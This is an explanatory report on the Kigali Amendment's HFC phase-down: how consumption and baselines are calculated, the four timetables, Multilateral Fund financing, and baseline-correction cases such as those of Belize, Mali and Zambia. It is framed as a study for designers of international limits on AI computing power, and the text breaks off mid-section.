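# The Kigali Amendment's control rules: baselines, timetables, licences, exemptions and trade with non-parties, and their use for limits on AI

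## What the Kigali Amendment controls

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that are used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners and strongly warm the climate when they escape. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries are phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it has been in force since 1 January 2019. Each country that joins has a starting level, called its baseline, and a timetable of falling limits. Developing countries start later than developed ones.

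People who design international limits on AI study these rules because a cap on computing power would raise the same drafting problems. Drafters would have to decide what to count, what starting level to use, how fast to tighten the limits for richer and poorer countries, and what to do about countries that don't join. Officials have administered the Kigali rules for several years, and some of the weaknesses are now visible.

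### From CFCs to HFCs

HFCs are the third generation of the same product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came first. In the early 1970s scientists warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light, and countries eventually responded with the Montreal Protocol. Industry moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone much less. HCFC-22 has 5.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-12, according to the tables in *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the amendment's full text as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Because HCFCs still do some damage, countries agreed to phase them out as well, and manufacturers turned to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone.

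HFCs trap heat. The standard measure is global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a tonne of a gas causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a has a GWP of 1,430, so the treaty counts one tonne of it as 1,430 tonnes "CO2-equivalent". Two of the older gases have higher GWPs (1,810 for HCFC-22 and 10,900 for CFC-12), but governments were worried about how fast HFC use was growing. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an Ozone Secretariat briefing note for the tenth anniversary, puts the growth of HFC consumption in 2016 at 10 to 15 per cent a year, as users replaced the older gases and the world bought more cooling appliances. The Secretariat estimates that HFCs account for only about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions today. Without the amendment, projections had annual HFC emissions almost tripling, from 1.45 billion tonnes CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26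 billion in 2050. The Secretariat expects the agreed timetables to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes in total by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Countries added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol because the treaty's phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals had created much of the demand for HFCs, and because the treaty already had a working system for limiting the production and sale of closely related chemicals.

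### A phase-down of production and consumption

At Kigali the parties added a list of eighteen HFCs to the Protocol and a new article, 2J, that limits them. The limits are a phase-down, in which the last step leaves each country 15 or 20 per cent of its baseline, with no end date. CFCs and HCFCs are subject to a phase-out, in which the permitted quantity falls to zero or very nearly. HCFCs are due to be phased out by 1 January 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for developing countries to service existing equipment. The parties had a practical reason not to cut HFCs to zero, since substitutes existed for many uses but not all. Ten years on, the Secretariat still lists some fire-suppression systems, such as those in aviation, as lacking a fully viable alternative, and says new propellants are hard to introduce in medical inhalers.

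The limits are in CO2-equivalent, so the amount of gas that last 15 or 20 per cent allows depends on which gas a country chooses. An allowance of 1,430 tonnes CO2-equivalent covers one tonne of HFC-134a, about 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32 (GWP 675) or 11.5 tonnes of HFC-152a (GWP 124). A country can therefore continue to cool more buildings as its limit shrinks, provided it keeps moving to gases with a lower GWP or to substances the amendment does not control.

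*Article 1* of the Protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, rather than as use or emissions. A government applying the rules therefore monitors chemical plants and ports, and does not have to track the millions of appliances from which the gas eventually leaks. Under the UN climate treaties, by contrast, countries account for what reaches the atmosphere. Those treaties still cover HFCs, and the parties wrote into the amendment that it takes nothing away from existing climate commitments. The Secretariat argues for the Montreal approach on the grounds that cutting supply does more than regulating leaks where substitutes exist.

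Gas already inside equipment, which specialists call a "bank", can leak for years without counting against any limit. Emissions will therefore lag behind the figures for consumption, perhaps by a long way. To reduce these leaks, the Secretariat urges governments to require technicians to recover old refrigerant and then reuse or destroy it. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, though these figures rest largely on governments' own reports.

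The amendment treats HFC-23 separately. With a GWP of 14,800, it is by far the strongest gas on the list, and it is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, so a cap on what companies sell would miss much of it. Since 2020, countries with HCFC-22 factories have had to destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable", using technology that the parties have approved, and to report emissions from each plant. This is the amendment's only direct control on emissions. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties again discussed a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and those that scientists infer from measurements of the air. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. The gap is a reason to be careful about any rule that relies on factories' accounts of their own emissions, but because it concerns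 a by-product, it is not evidence that countries misreport the HFCs they make for sale.

### Who is bound

A party to the Montreal Protocol is bound by the HFC limits only if it also ratifies the amendment. The amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, and it had them more than a year before its start date of 1 January 2019. A country that ratifies now is bound from the ninetieth day afterwards. Madagascar, for instance, ratified on 10 August 2026 and became bound on 8 November, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

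*Decision XXXVII/17*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, recorded 169 ratifications of the Amendment as of 7 November 2025. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to Secretariat figures reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that have not ratified include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

Several of these countries had won special terms in 2016. Iran, Iraq and Qatar are three of the ten developing countries with the latest timetable, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are two of the five former Soviet states with an easier start than other developed countries. Special terms evidently do not guarantee that a country joins. Iran, Iraq and Qatar may see little need to hurry, since their first limit would not apply until 2028.

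### The amendment and the decision beside it

The treaty text alone does not show which timetable applies to Pakistan. It contains the percentages, years and GWPs, but several provisions apply a second, later schedule only where "the Parties may decide" that a party follows it. The parties made those decisions at the meeting where they adopted the amendment, and recorded them in a separate document, *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes. *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the ten developing countries and the five former Soviet states concerned.

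The parties handled the exemption for very hot countries in the same way. One sentence in the amendment makes the limits subject to a high-ambient-temperature exemption, based on criteria the parties decide. The decision contains the temperature test, the three kinds of air conditioner and the list of 34 countries.

The two documents differ in how they take effect and in how easily governments can change them. The amendment needs ratification, country by country, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) was a guide for governments preparing that step. The decision needed only agreement at the meeting, and a later meeting can revise it in the same way, with no new round of ratifications. The parties planned for this: they asked their technical experts to recommend, every four years, kinds of equipment to add to the exemption or take off it. (Parties can also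 change the percentages in the treaty text without ratification, through a procedure called adjustment.)

Because the lists are in a decision, countries can raise them again whenever they have a reason to. In July 2026, Azerbaijan, which had just ratified the amendment and is not one of the five countries on the list, asked for a discussion of the two paragraphs that contain the easier terms for former Soviet states (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

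### The institutions

Four bodies run the system, and the Ozone Secretariat serves as their office. The Meeting of the Parties, which all parties may attend, gathers every year and, according to the Secretariat, decides all matters under the Protocol. The Meeting elects ten parties to the Implementation Committee for two years. According to the Secretariat's *Implementation Committee*, the committee reviews data and possible breaches, seeks an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the Meeting. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel is the expert body on substitutes and their costs. Under the Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, it supplies technical information but does not recommend policy. Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying.

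The parties do not always resolve matters amicably. In November 2025 the Meeting suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs with all other parties, the first suspension of that kind. The same Meeting failed to agree on the membership of the Implementation Committee, so the parties had to call an extraordinary meeting the following July to settle it.

In decision XXVIII/2 the parties recognised that developed countries would provide "sufficient additional financial resources" for the HFC phase-down, and they have argued since about how much is sufficient. The Panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report from the week of the negotiations. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years. The previous three-year package was just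 under $1 billion.

This nominally covers about half of what the experts asked for. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the Panel used baselines instead of countries' actual consumption and assumed, optimistically by its own admission, that all 19 developing countries then outside the amendment would ratify it. The $335 million left over from the last package also gives some support to the donors' complaint that it far exceeded what developing countries needed. Still, several developing countries, including China and Indonesia, had pressed for a sum that matched the Panel's findings and did not get it.

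### One cylinder through all the rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a trader in Madagascar orders a cylinder holding 10 kilograms of HFC-134a from a factory in China, to refill shop refrigerators. Multiplying 10 kilograms by the gas's global warming potential of 1,430 gives 14.3 tonnes CO2-equivalent. China adds 14.3 tonnes to its production, but it subtracts the same amount as an export when it calculates its consumption, so its consumption is unchanged. Madagascar adds 14.3 tonnes to its consumption as an import, so the cylinder counts as consumption only once, in Madagascar.

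Madagascar then has to fit the 14.3 tonnes under its limit for 2027. It belongs to the larger group of developing countries, whose first limit, in force since 2024, is a freeze at 100 per cent of the baseline. The trader needs a licence to import the cylinder. The amendment gives each new party three months to set up a licensing system for HFCs, so Madagascar has until 8 February 2027. Licensing alone doesn't limit total imports, so the government also has to restrict the amount it licenses each year, and it can do this with a quota. After the year ends, the government reports its imports to the Secretariat, and if the total is over the limit, the case goes to the Implementation Committee.

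Nobody counts the gas again after that. If it leaks out of a refrigerator in 2031, Madagascar's consumption for 2031 does not change. If a technician recovers it and uses it in another machine, that does not count as production. If the same 10 kilograms had arrived sealed inside new air conditioners, they would have counted towards the consumption of the country that filled the machines, not Madagascar's, because the definition of a controlled substance excludes gas in a manufactured product.

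From 2033, parties may no longer trade HFCs with a state that has not accepted the controls on them. Madagascar, for example, could still import a cylinder from China, which has accepted the controls, but its customs officers would have to turn away an identical cylinder from a country that has not.

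## Calculating HFC consumption and a country's baseline

To check whether a country is within its HFC limit, an official needs the country's consumption for the year and its baseline. Both are in tonnes CO2-equivalent and come from the same kinds of record, mainly customs papers and factory returns. The baseline deserves more care because each limit is a percentage of it, so an error in it distorts every limit until somebody corrects it, not just one year's result.

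### One total for eighteen gases

The amendment lists a GWP for each of the eighteen HFCs it controls. In the Ozone Secretariat's published text, the values range from 53 for HFC-152 to 14,800 for HFC-23. Three of the most common cooling gases are HFC-32 (675), HFC-134a (1,430) and HFC-125 (3,500). To calculate consumption, an official multiplies the weight of each gas by its GWP, adds production and imports, and subtracts exports.

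Many refrigerants are blends, which the table doesn't list. R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by weight. The official enters a tonne of R-410A as half a tonne of each gas, which comes to 337.5 plus 1,750, or 2,087.5 tonnes CO2-equivalent.

Weighting by GWP changes which gases look important. According to EIA (2026), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, HFC-32 and HFC-134a made up 56 per cent of the HFCs that developing countries used in 2024 by weight. Measured in CO2-equivalent, three blends with high GWPs (R-410A, R-404A and R-507A) made up 47 per cent of the total. The most extreme case is HFC-23, which seventeen countries reported using in 2024, for firefighting among other things (EIA, 2025). The 1,582 tonnes they used count as 23.4 million tonnes CO2-equivalent, the same as about 16,000 tonnes of HFC-134a.

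The limit applies to the total, not to each gas, so a government can choose what to cut. It can start where substitutes are cheap and leave difficult uses, such as medical inhalers, until later. If a country's air-conditioner factories replace 100 tonnes of R-410A with 100 tonnes of HFC-32, their share of the total falls by two-thirds, from 208,750 to 67,500 tonnes CO2-equivalent.

This freedom can prolong a country's use of HFCs. HFC-32 is itself on the list, and a country that fills its buildings with HFC-32 machines will need the gas for years to service them. EIA raises this objection to Thailand's plan, which would allow air conditioners to use refrigerants with a GWP of up to 700. It wants Thailand to go straight to propane, which has a GWP of 3. Under the treaty, Thailand can decide for itself, provided its total HFC consumption stays under the limit.

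Scientists sometimes revise their estimates of GWP, but governments must use the values listed in the treaty. The parties can change those values by adjustment under Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Protocol, which the amendment extended to cover GWPs.

However, a change would affect some countries more than others. Suppose the parties raised the value for HFC-32 by 10 per cent and recalculated consumption and baselines. If a country used mostly R-410A in its baseline years and has since moved to HFC-32, its current consumption would rise by nearly 10 per cent and its baseline by much less. It would have less room under its limit even if it bought no more HFCs. Fixed values are slightly out of date, but they let importers and factories plan.

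### What the total leaves out

Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants with very low GWPs, are not on the amendment's list, so they count as zero. Many newer refrigerants are blends of HFOs and HFCs, and an official counts only the HFC part. A tonne of a blend that is 70 per cent HFC-32 and 30 per cent HFO counts as 472.5 tonnes CO2-equivalent. This gives countries a reason to move to HFOs, but EIA prefers hydrocarbons and other natural refrigerants because of growing concern that HFOs lead to pollution by PFAS, a class of very persistent fluorine compounds.

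The total also excludes feedstock, which is gas that a factory uses up entirely in making another chemical. Article 1 of the Protocol subtracts it from production on the reasoning that it never reaches a customer. Production for feedstock reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024 across all the chemicals that the Protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Much of this is older ozone-depleting chemicals and HCFCs, so the figure is a poor guide to HFCs, but it shows how much material a feedstock exclusion can cover. Whether the exclusion is harmless depends on how much feedstock leaks from the factories.

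Producers may also subtract gas that they destroy with an approved technology. Because the accounts run by calendar year, a factory that makes unwanted gas in December and destroys it in January appears to have overproduced. The European Union, France and Spain all reported excesses for 2024 that consisted of gas that was made unintentionally and was still waiting to be destroyed.

Gas inside imported equipment does not count towards the importing country's consumption, as the example of the cylinder for Madagascar showed. This affects baselines as well as annual totals. If two countries install the same number of air conditioners each year, but one fills them in its own factories and the other imports them already filled, the manufacturing country will have a much higher baseline. The importing country's baseline will consist largely of the gas its technicians use for repairs.

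### The four baseline formulas

In all four formulas, a government averages its HFC consumption over three years, then adds a share of its HCFC baseline, the starting level for its existing phase-out of HCFCs.

| Countries | Years for average HFC consumption | Share of HCFC baseline added |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% |
| Five former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 25% |
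| Developing countries, Group 1 | 2020–2022 | 65% |
| Developing countries, Group 2 | 2024–2026 | 65% |

The HCFC baseline comes from older rules. For a developing country, it is average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010. For a developed country, it is HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8 per cent of that year's CFC consumption, which is why a treaty about HFCs also gives GWPs for CFCs. The treaty gives GWPs only for the most commercially important HCFCs. For the others, which are most of those listed, it uses a GWP of zero until the parties supply a value.

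The HCFC share protects countries that switched to HFCs late. If the baseline counted HFCs alone, a country whose air conditioners still used HCFC-22 in 2020 would start with almost no HFC allowance, just as the HCFC rules were forcing it to give up HCFC-22. Adding part of the HCFC baseline gives that country room to use HFCs for a while.

The 65 per cent figure matches the legal limit on HCFC use in developing countries from 2020 to 2024, which was 65 per cent of each country's HCFC baseline. Group 1's baseline years fall in that period, so the formula in effect converts the whole remaining HCFC allowance into HFCs. Developed countries had an HCFC limit of 25 per cent during their own baseline years. The five former Soviet states got that full share, and other developed countries got 15 per cent.

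The match is poor for Group 2 because the HCFC limit for developing countries fell to 32.5 per cent of the baseline in 2025. In two of Group 2's three baseline years, the formula therefore credits these countries with twice the HCFCs they may legally use. Where HFCs have already replaced some of those HCFCs, the baseline includes both the new HFCs, counted in full in the three-year average, and the HCFCs they replaced, counted through the 65 per cent. Pakistan, India and the Gulf states will therefore have looser baselines than the same formula gave Group 1, unless they moved from HCFCs to something other than HFCs.

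A country that makes HFCs also has a production baseline, calculated with the same formula but using production figures instead of consumption figures. Production needs a separate limit because exports reduce a country's calculated consumption. If a country makes 300 tonnes of HFC-134a and exports 200, its production is 429,000 tonnes CO2-equivalent but its consumption is 143,000. A limit on consumption alone would let its factories keep increasing production as long as they exported the extra.

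The production formula also protects existing producers from new ones, whether or not the parties intended it. A country that made no HFCs or HCFCs in the relevant years has a production baseline of zero, so its production limit, which is a percentage of that baseline, is also zero. Nigeria is in that position, according to EIA.

Recording both production and consumption allows a rough check of the figures. One country's export is another's import, so world production and world consumption should be about equal over several years. EIA applied a version of this test to HCFCs and found that developing countries had reported more production than consumption in every year since 2014. The accumulated excess was enough for 1.7 years of consumption at the 2025 limit. Exports to developed countries and growing stocks could account for some of this excess. Imports that customs officers never recorded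 would produce the same gap.

### A worked baseline

For example, a Group 1 country might have used 100 tonnes each of HFC-134a and R-410A every year from 2020 to 2022. Its HCFC baseline, based on 2009 and 2010, might be 200 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a GWP of 1,810.

| Step | Calculation | Tonnes CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | 100 × 1,430 | 143,000 |
| HFC-32 in the R-410A | 50 × 675 | 33,750 |
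| HFC-125 in the R-410A | 50 × 3,500 | 175,000 |
| **Average HFC consumption** | | **351,750** |
| HCFC baseline | 200 × 1,810 | 362,000 |
| 65% of the HCFC baseline | 0.65 × 362,000 | 235,300 |
| **HFC baseline** | 351,750 + 235,300 | **587,050** |

The country's baseline is 587,050 tonnes, 67 per cent more than it actually consumed in 2020–22. The freeze that began in 2024 sets the first limit at this baseline, so the country can still increase its HFC use by two-thirds. The 10 per cent cut in 2029 lowers the limit to 528,345 tonnes, which is still 50 per cent above 2020–22 consumption. The country would not have to use less than it did in 2020–22 until 2040, when the limit drops to half the baseline.

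The larger the HCFC share of a country's baseline, the more its HFC use can grow before it reaches a limit. Here HCFCs make up 40 per cent of the baseline, so actual HFC use in 2020–22 was the other 60 per cent, and any limit above 60 per cent leaves room to grow. The 2029 limit is 90 per cent of the baseline, so it requires a cut from 2020–22 levels only if the HCFC share is below 10 per cent.

### How much slack countries have

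Very few countries are below that threshold. Developing countries that want money from the Multilateral Fund submit national plans with a consumption target for 2029. EIA compared these targets with the countries' average consumption in the baseline years, 2020–22. The target was higher in 69 of the 84 plans the Fund had approved by June 2026. The table shows some of the plans that countries submitted in late 2025 and mid-2026, using data from EIA's tables. Baselines are in tonnes CO2-equivalent, and the last two columns compare each figure with the country's average consumption in 2020–22.

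| Country | HFC baseline | HCFC part of baseline | HFC use in 2024 | Target for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 389,992 | 60% | +152% | +114% |
| Bhutan | 13,105 | 50% | −2% | +82% |
| Ethiopia | 347,035 | 34% | −13% | +36% |
| Brazil | 72,897,680 | 27% | −18% | +23% |
| Thailand | 59,270,951 | 27% | −24% | +10% |
| Uganda | 39,432 | 8% | −2% | −2% |
| Serbia | 3,261,874 | 6% | −6% | −5% |

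EIA describes a strong correlation between the HCFC part of a country's baseline and the growth that its plan permits. Most of this correlation follows from the baseline formula. A country can allow less growth by promising a larger cut than the treaty requires. Thailand did this with a target 20 per cent below its baseline, but that target is still above its HFC use in 2020–22. Brazil, which proposed the minimum cut for 2029, could increase its HFC use by half from the 2024 level and still meet its target.

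A target is only a ceiling, though, so these figures do not show that HFC use is rising. In developing countries as a whole, HFC production and consumption started falling in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The figures do show that the early limits are not what is bringing consumption down in most countries. Possible causes include the price of refrigerants, the designs that manufacturers adopt for all their markets, national bans, and governments' preparations for the later steps.

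### The case for generous baselines

The formula looked less generous in 2016, when world HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. If consumption in the worked example's country had grown by 10 per cent a year from 2021, the middle of its baseline period, the country would have used up its 67 per cent of slack and exceeded its limit in 2027. At 15 per cent a year, it would have exceeded the limit in 2025, the second year of the freeze. Negotiators who expected such growth could reasonably think 65 per cent was about right.

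HFC use did grow quickly in some countries. Botswana's rose by 152 per cent between 2020–22 and 2024, which brought it to within 150 tonnes CO2-equivalent of its baseline. Mongolia exceeded its limit by 19 per cent in 2025, even though HCFCs account for nearly half of its baseline. Of the 122 developing countries for which EIA had baseline data and a recent consumption figure, 14 had reported consumption above their baselines, and 11 of those were at least 25 per cent over. A few of the figures may be for 2023, before the freeze began. Many more countries would have been in breach if the baselines had not included HCFCs.

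A tight limit can force a small country to cut its HFC imports abruptly, as happened in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Its limit is 25,280 tonnes CO2-equivalent a year, which equals less than 18 tonnes of HFC-134a. Tourism is increasing the demand for cooling, and in 2024 the country consumed 45,975 tonnes CO2-equivalent. The government then restricted imports so severely that consumption fell to 17,599 tonnes in 2025, back under the limit, but it told the Ozone Secretariat that technicians had great difficulty getting enough gas for repairs. It has raised the import quota for 2026 and plans to comply again from 2027. A country with more room under its limit could have slowed the growth in its consumption gradually.

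Ratification is also voluntary, and a baseline well above current use makes it easier for a government to ratify because the costs come later. This argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe which countries would have stayed out under a stricter formula. Wide membership is consistent with it, but Iran, Iraq and Qatar have stayed out even though their baselines would be among the loosest.

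### The case against

The best-supported objection is that 65 per cent overstates the amount of HCFCs countries still had to replace. EIA calculates that in 2020–22 developing countries' HCFC consumption averaged 41 per cent of their HCFC baselines. This figure is slightly unreliable because it is a simple average of three yearly percentages that cover different sets of countries. The 2020 data cover 147 countries, but the 2021 and 2022 data cover only about 125, whose combined baselines are less than half as large. In 2020, consumption across all 147 countries was 49 per cent of the baseline. The true three-year average is therefore probably somewhat above 41 per cent, but it is hard to see how it could be close to 65.

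Growth was also slower than expected in many places. The eleven Group 1 plans that went to the Fund in December 2025 all predicted that HFC use would grow substantially without intervention, most commonly by 3 to 6 per cent a year. Yet five of the eleven countries had used less in 2024 than in their baseline years.

The slack also makes it hard to measure what the Fund's money achieves. EIA cites a paper by the Fund's secretariat, which found that almost all the approved plans would appear to make the climate worse if they were measured against countries' latest consumption. The same plans show a benefit when measured against a forecast of consumption without them. The forecast is the right comparison in principle, but if it treats the 65 per cent as real demand, the calculated benefit will include preventing consumption that was never likely. EIA recommends replacing the 65 per cent in these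 forecasts with each country's actual HCFC use. It also warns that the Fund may count the same benefit twice if it has already been credited to a country's HCFC plan.

Another problem is that developing countries could raise their baselines by buying extra gas, because their baseline years were all still in the future when the parties met in Kigali. Group 1 had more than three years' notice, and Group 2 had more than seven. Developed countries could not do this because their baselines use 2011 to 2013, which had already passed.

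A country can raise its later limits considerably by consuming more HFCs in its baseline years. An extra tonne in one of those years adds a third of a tonne to the three-year average, and so to the baseline. For a Group 2 country, the annual limits from 2028 to 2046 add up to sixteen times the baseline. An extra tonne consumed in 2024 therefore allows the country to consume about 5.3 more tonnes over those nineteen years, and a smaller extra amount each year after that.

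The United Arab Emirates, a Group 2 country, reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes CO2-equivalent in 2024, its first baseline year. EIA points out that this is the second-highest total of any developing country, after China's, and over 20 per cent more than India's and Brazil's combined. The Emirates' HCFC baseline was only the eighth highest. Nothing published shows why the figure is so large. It could reflect real demand in a hot and fast-growing economy, stockpiling by traders, a reporting mistake, or a deliberate attempt to secure a high baseline. If the figure is correct, and those for 2025 and 2026 are similar, the country will benefit from a high baseline until the middle of the century.

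EIA found that several Group 1 countries with plans before the Fund in December 2025 had also reported erratic consumption or unusually large increases during 2020–22. The Fund's executive committee is due to discuss large fluctuations in baseline years at its December 2026 meeting, as part of deciding how to calculate the reductions that countries must make in return for funding. The Fund can't change a country's baseline, but funding agreements offer a second way to deal with slack, because a country that wants money can agree to a target below its treaty limit.

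### Correcting a baseline

Governments calculate their baselines from their own records, and some of those records are wrong. A government that wants to change its figures applies to the Implementation Committee, which examines the request with the Ozone Secretariat and the Multilateral Fund. If the committee is satisfied, it sends a draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties for approval.

In 2003, the parties set out what a government must show to correct its baseline figures. It has to identify the years in question, explain why the existing figures are wrong, and show why the new ones are right, including how it collected and checked them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19* lists evidence the government could include, such as invoices, shipping and customs documents, surveys, and figures on economic growth and consumption trends. The documents may come from the country's trading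 partners, which helps a government with poor archives because the exporter may have kept the paperwork.

Parties now routinely ask to revise their HFC baseline data. Six had requests before the committee in late 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and five did in July 2026. The errors behind the July requests arose in different ways.

Belize had used the wrong factors when converting units. After checking invoices and import licences, it corrected its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 tonnes CO2-equivalent to 112,035, about a tenth as much. Its three-year average fell from 444,384 to 105,271 tonnes. Belize adds 57,879 tonnes for HCFCs to both averages, so its baseline drops by 67 per cent, from 502,263 to 163,150 tonnes. Belize was asking for a tighter limit. It consumed 124,155 tonnes in 2024, so the mistaken baseline would have allowed it to quadruple its HFC use. The Ozone Secretariat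 did its own reconciliation and got matching amounts, and the committee sent the Meeting of the Parties a draft decision approving the change.

In July the committee accepted none of the other requests it examined, all of which would raise limits. Armenia wants its baseline raised by 56 per cent. Its representative has acknowledged gaps in past controls, scarce data on blends and difficulty in tracking refrigerant bought online. The committee found the evidence insufficient at four earlier meetings. An independent check of Armenia's consumption will now include the baseline years, with results due in 2027. The results matter because the 664,716 tonnes Armenia reported for 2023 is 40 per cent above its current baseline but would be below the revised one.

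Mali is asking for much more, an increase of 273.5 per cent. It compiled its original figures without a survey because it lacked the money, and its import licensing did not work fully during the baseline years. It has since done a survey and extrapolated the results to parts of the market that the survey missed. Its only supporting documents were signed declarations from importers. Mali says invoices and customs records are unavailable because of the conflict in the country since 2012, and the committee gave it more time. If the request succeeds, Mali's limit will rise from 399,935 to about 1.49 million tonnes, which is still less than the 1.77 million it reported using in 2024.

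Somalia wants to correct only its 2022 figure, adding 600,824 tonnes, an increase of 172 per cent. This would raise its baseline by about 16 per cent, because the baseline averages three years and includes an HCFC share. Somalia has struggled to produce the evidence, partly because its intelligence agency keeps the records of imported chemicals. Its motive is less obvious than Armenia's or Mali's, since its 2024 consumption was already below its existing baseline. EIA reported that Somalia has also agreed to keep its current target for 2029 if the revision succeeds. This removes much of the suspicion that a request for a higher limit normally raises.

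If the committee accepted importers' declarations as proof, any country over its limit could collect some and ask for a new baseline. But requiring invoices and customs papers makes correction hardest for countries where war or poverty destroyed the records, and whose first figures are also the most likely to be wrong.

Errors in old HCFC data can also make a country's HFC baseline wrong, because the HCFC baseline is part of the calculation. For a country in Group 1, a mistake in the 2009 data still affects the HFC limit in 2045. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties decided in 2025 that Bosnia and Herzegovina had justified a revision of its HCFC consumption for 2009.

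### Counting blends twice

Zambia reported consumption of 857,857 tonnes CO2-equivalent for 2024, against a limit of 699,513, and the parties declared it in non-compliance in 2025. When officials rechecked the data, they found that they had counted refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and again as their components. After they removed the duplicates and compared the result with the revenue authority's import records, the total fell to 616,171 tonnes, which was within the limit.

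A country can easily count the same gas twice. If the country in the worked example recorded 100 tonnes of R-410A, and also 50 tonnes of HFC-32 and 50 tonnes of HFC-125 from the same shipments, its consumption would appear to be 560,500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent instead of 351,750. The reporting systems do not make this mistake easier to avoid. Countries list pure gases and blends as they use them when they report to the Multilateral Fund, but their reports under the treaty may list pure gases, blends or a combination. The Fund's secretariat told the committee in July that it still finds the two sets of data hard to reconcile.

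Double counting in a year with a limit can make a compliant country appear to exceed it, which soon prompts an investigation, whereas double counting in a baseline year raises the country's limit without prompting anyone to check. Belize, however, found and reported an error in its favour. Nigeria, too, had to plan deeper cuts after the parties approved its revised baseline, according to EIA. Other baselines may well be inflated, but no one has had a reason to check them.

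### Unusual years and missing years

For Group 1, two of the three baseline years fell in the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a three-year average offers little protection against a shock that lasts two years. A country that imported little refrigerant in 2020 and 2021 because its hotels were empty has a low average, and therefore a low limit after the tourists return. The parties addressed the pandemic's effects on the HFC baselines of certain countries in decision XXXV/16. Under that decision, the committee has deferred the case of Saint Lucia, whose reported consumption is above its baseline, until data for 2026 are available.

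Other countries have gaps in their figures. A government should submit its baseline data within six months of ratifying, but in July 2026 six recent joiners had missed that deadline for one or more years: Azerbaijan, the Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saudi Arabia. The HCFC part of their baselines should already be on file from the earlier phase-out, but HCFC records don't show how far a country had already moved to HFCs, so they can't supply the missing HFC part. Without the HFC figures, the committee cannot check whether a country is complying.

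Late ratification makes a baseline harder to calculate. Azerbaijan ratified in late 2025, and as a developed country under the Protocol it has to establish its HFC imports from 2011 to 2013. In July 2026 it asked the other parties to clarify its status and cited the difficulty of setting a baseline as one of its practical concerns, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Its status also affects the formula, because Azerbaijan adds 15 per cent of its HCFC baseline on the standard terms but would add 25 per cent on the terms for the five former Soviet states.

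## The four timetables and how they can be changed

Each country belongs to one of four groups, and its group and the year determine what percentage of its baseline it may use. Article 2J of the amendment text on the Ozone Secretariat's website sets the percentages for developed countries, and Article 5, paragraph 8 qua, sets those for developing countries. The percentages apply to consumption and, in countries that make HFCs, to production.

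| Group | First limit | Second limit | Third limit | Fourth limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 90% (2019–23) | 60% (2024–28) | 30% (2029–33) | 20% (2034–35) | 15% (from 2036) |
| Five former Soviet states | 95% (2020–24) | 65% (2025–28) | 30% (2029–33) | 20% (2034–35) | 15% (from 2036) |
| Developing countries, Group 1 | 100% (2024–28) | 90% (2029–34) | 70% (2035–39) | 50% (2040–44) | 20% (from 2045) |
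| Developing countries, Group 2 | 100% (2028–31) | 90% (2032–36) | 80% (2037–41) | 70% (2042–46) | 15% (from 2047) |

Each limit covers one calendar year. A country that stays under its limit in 2028 cannot add the unused part to its limit for 2029. But its traders can get much the same result by importing up to the 2028 limit and storing what they don't sell, because imports count when the gas enters the country, not when it is used.

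### Finding a country's timetable

The official needs to know whether the country is an Article 5 party and whether the parties named it in decision XXVIII/2. Article 5 parties are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person when the Protocol took effect for them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's October 2026 briefing.

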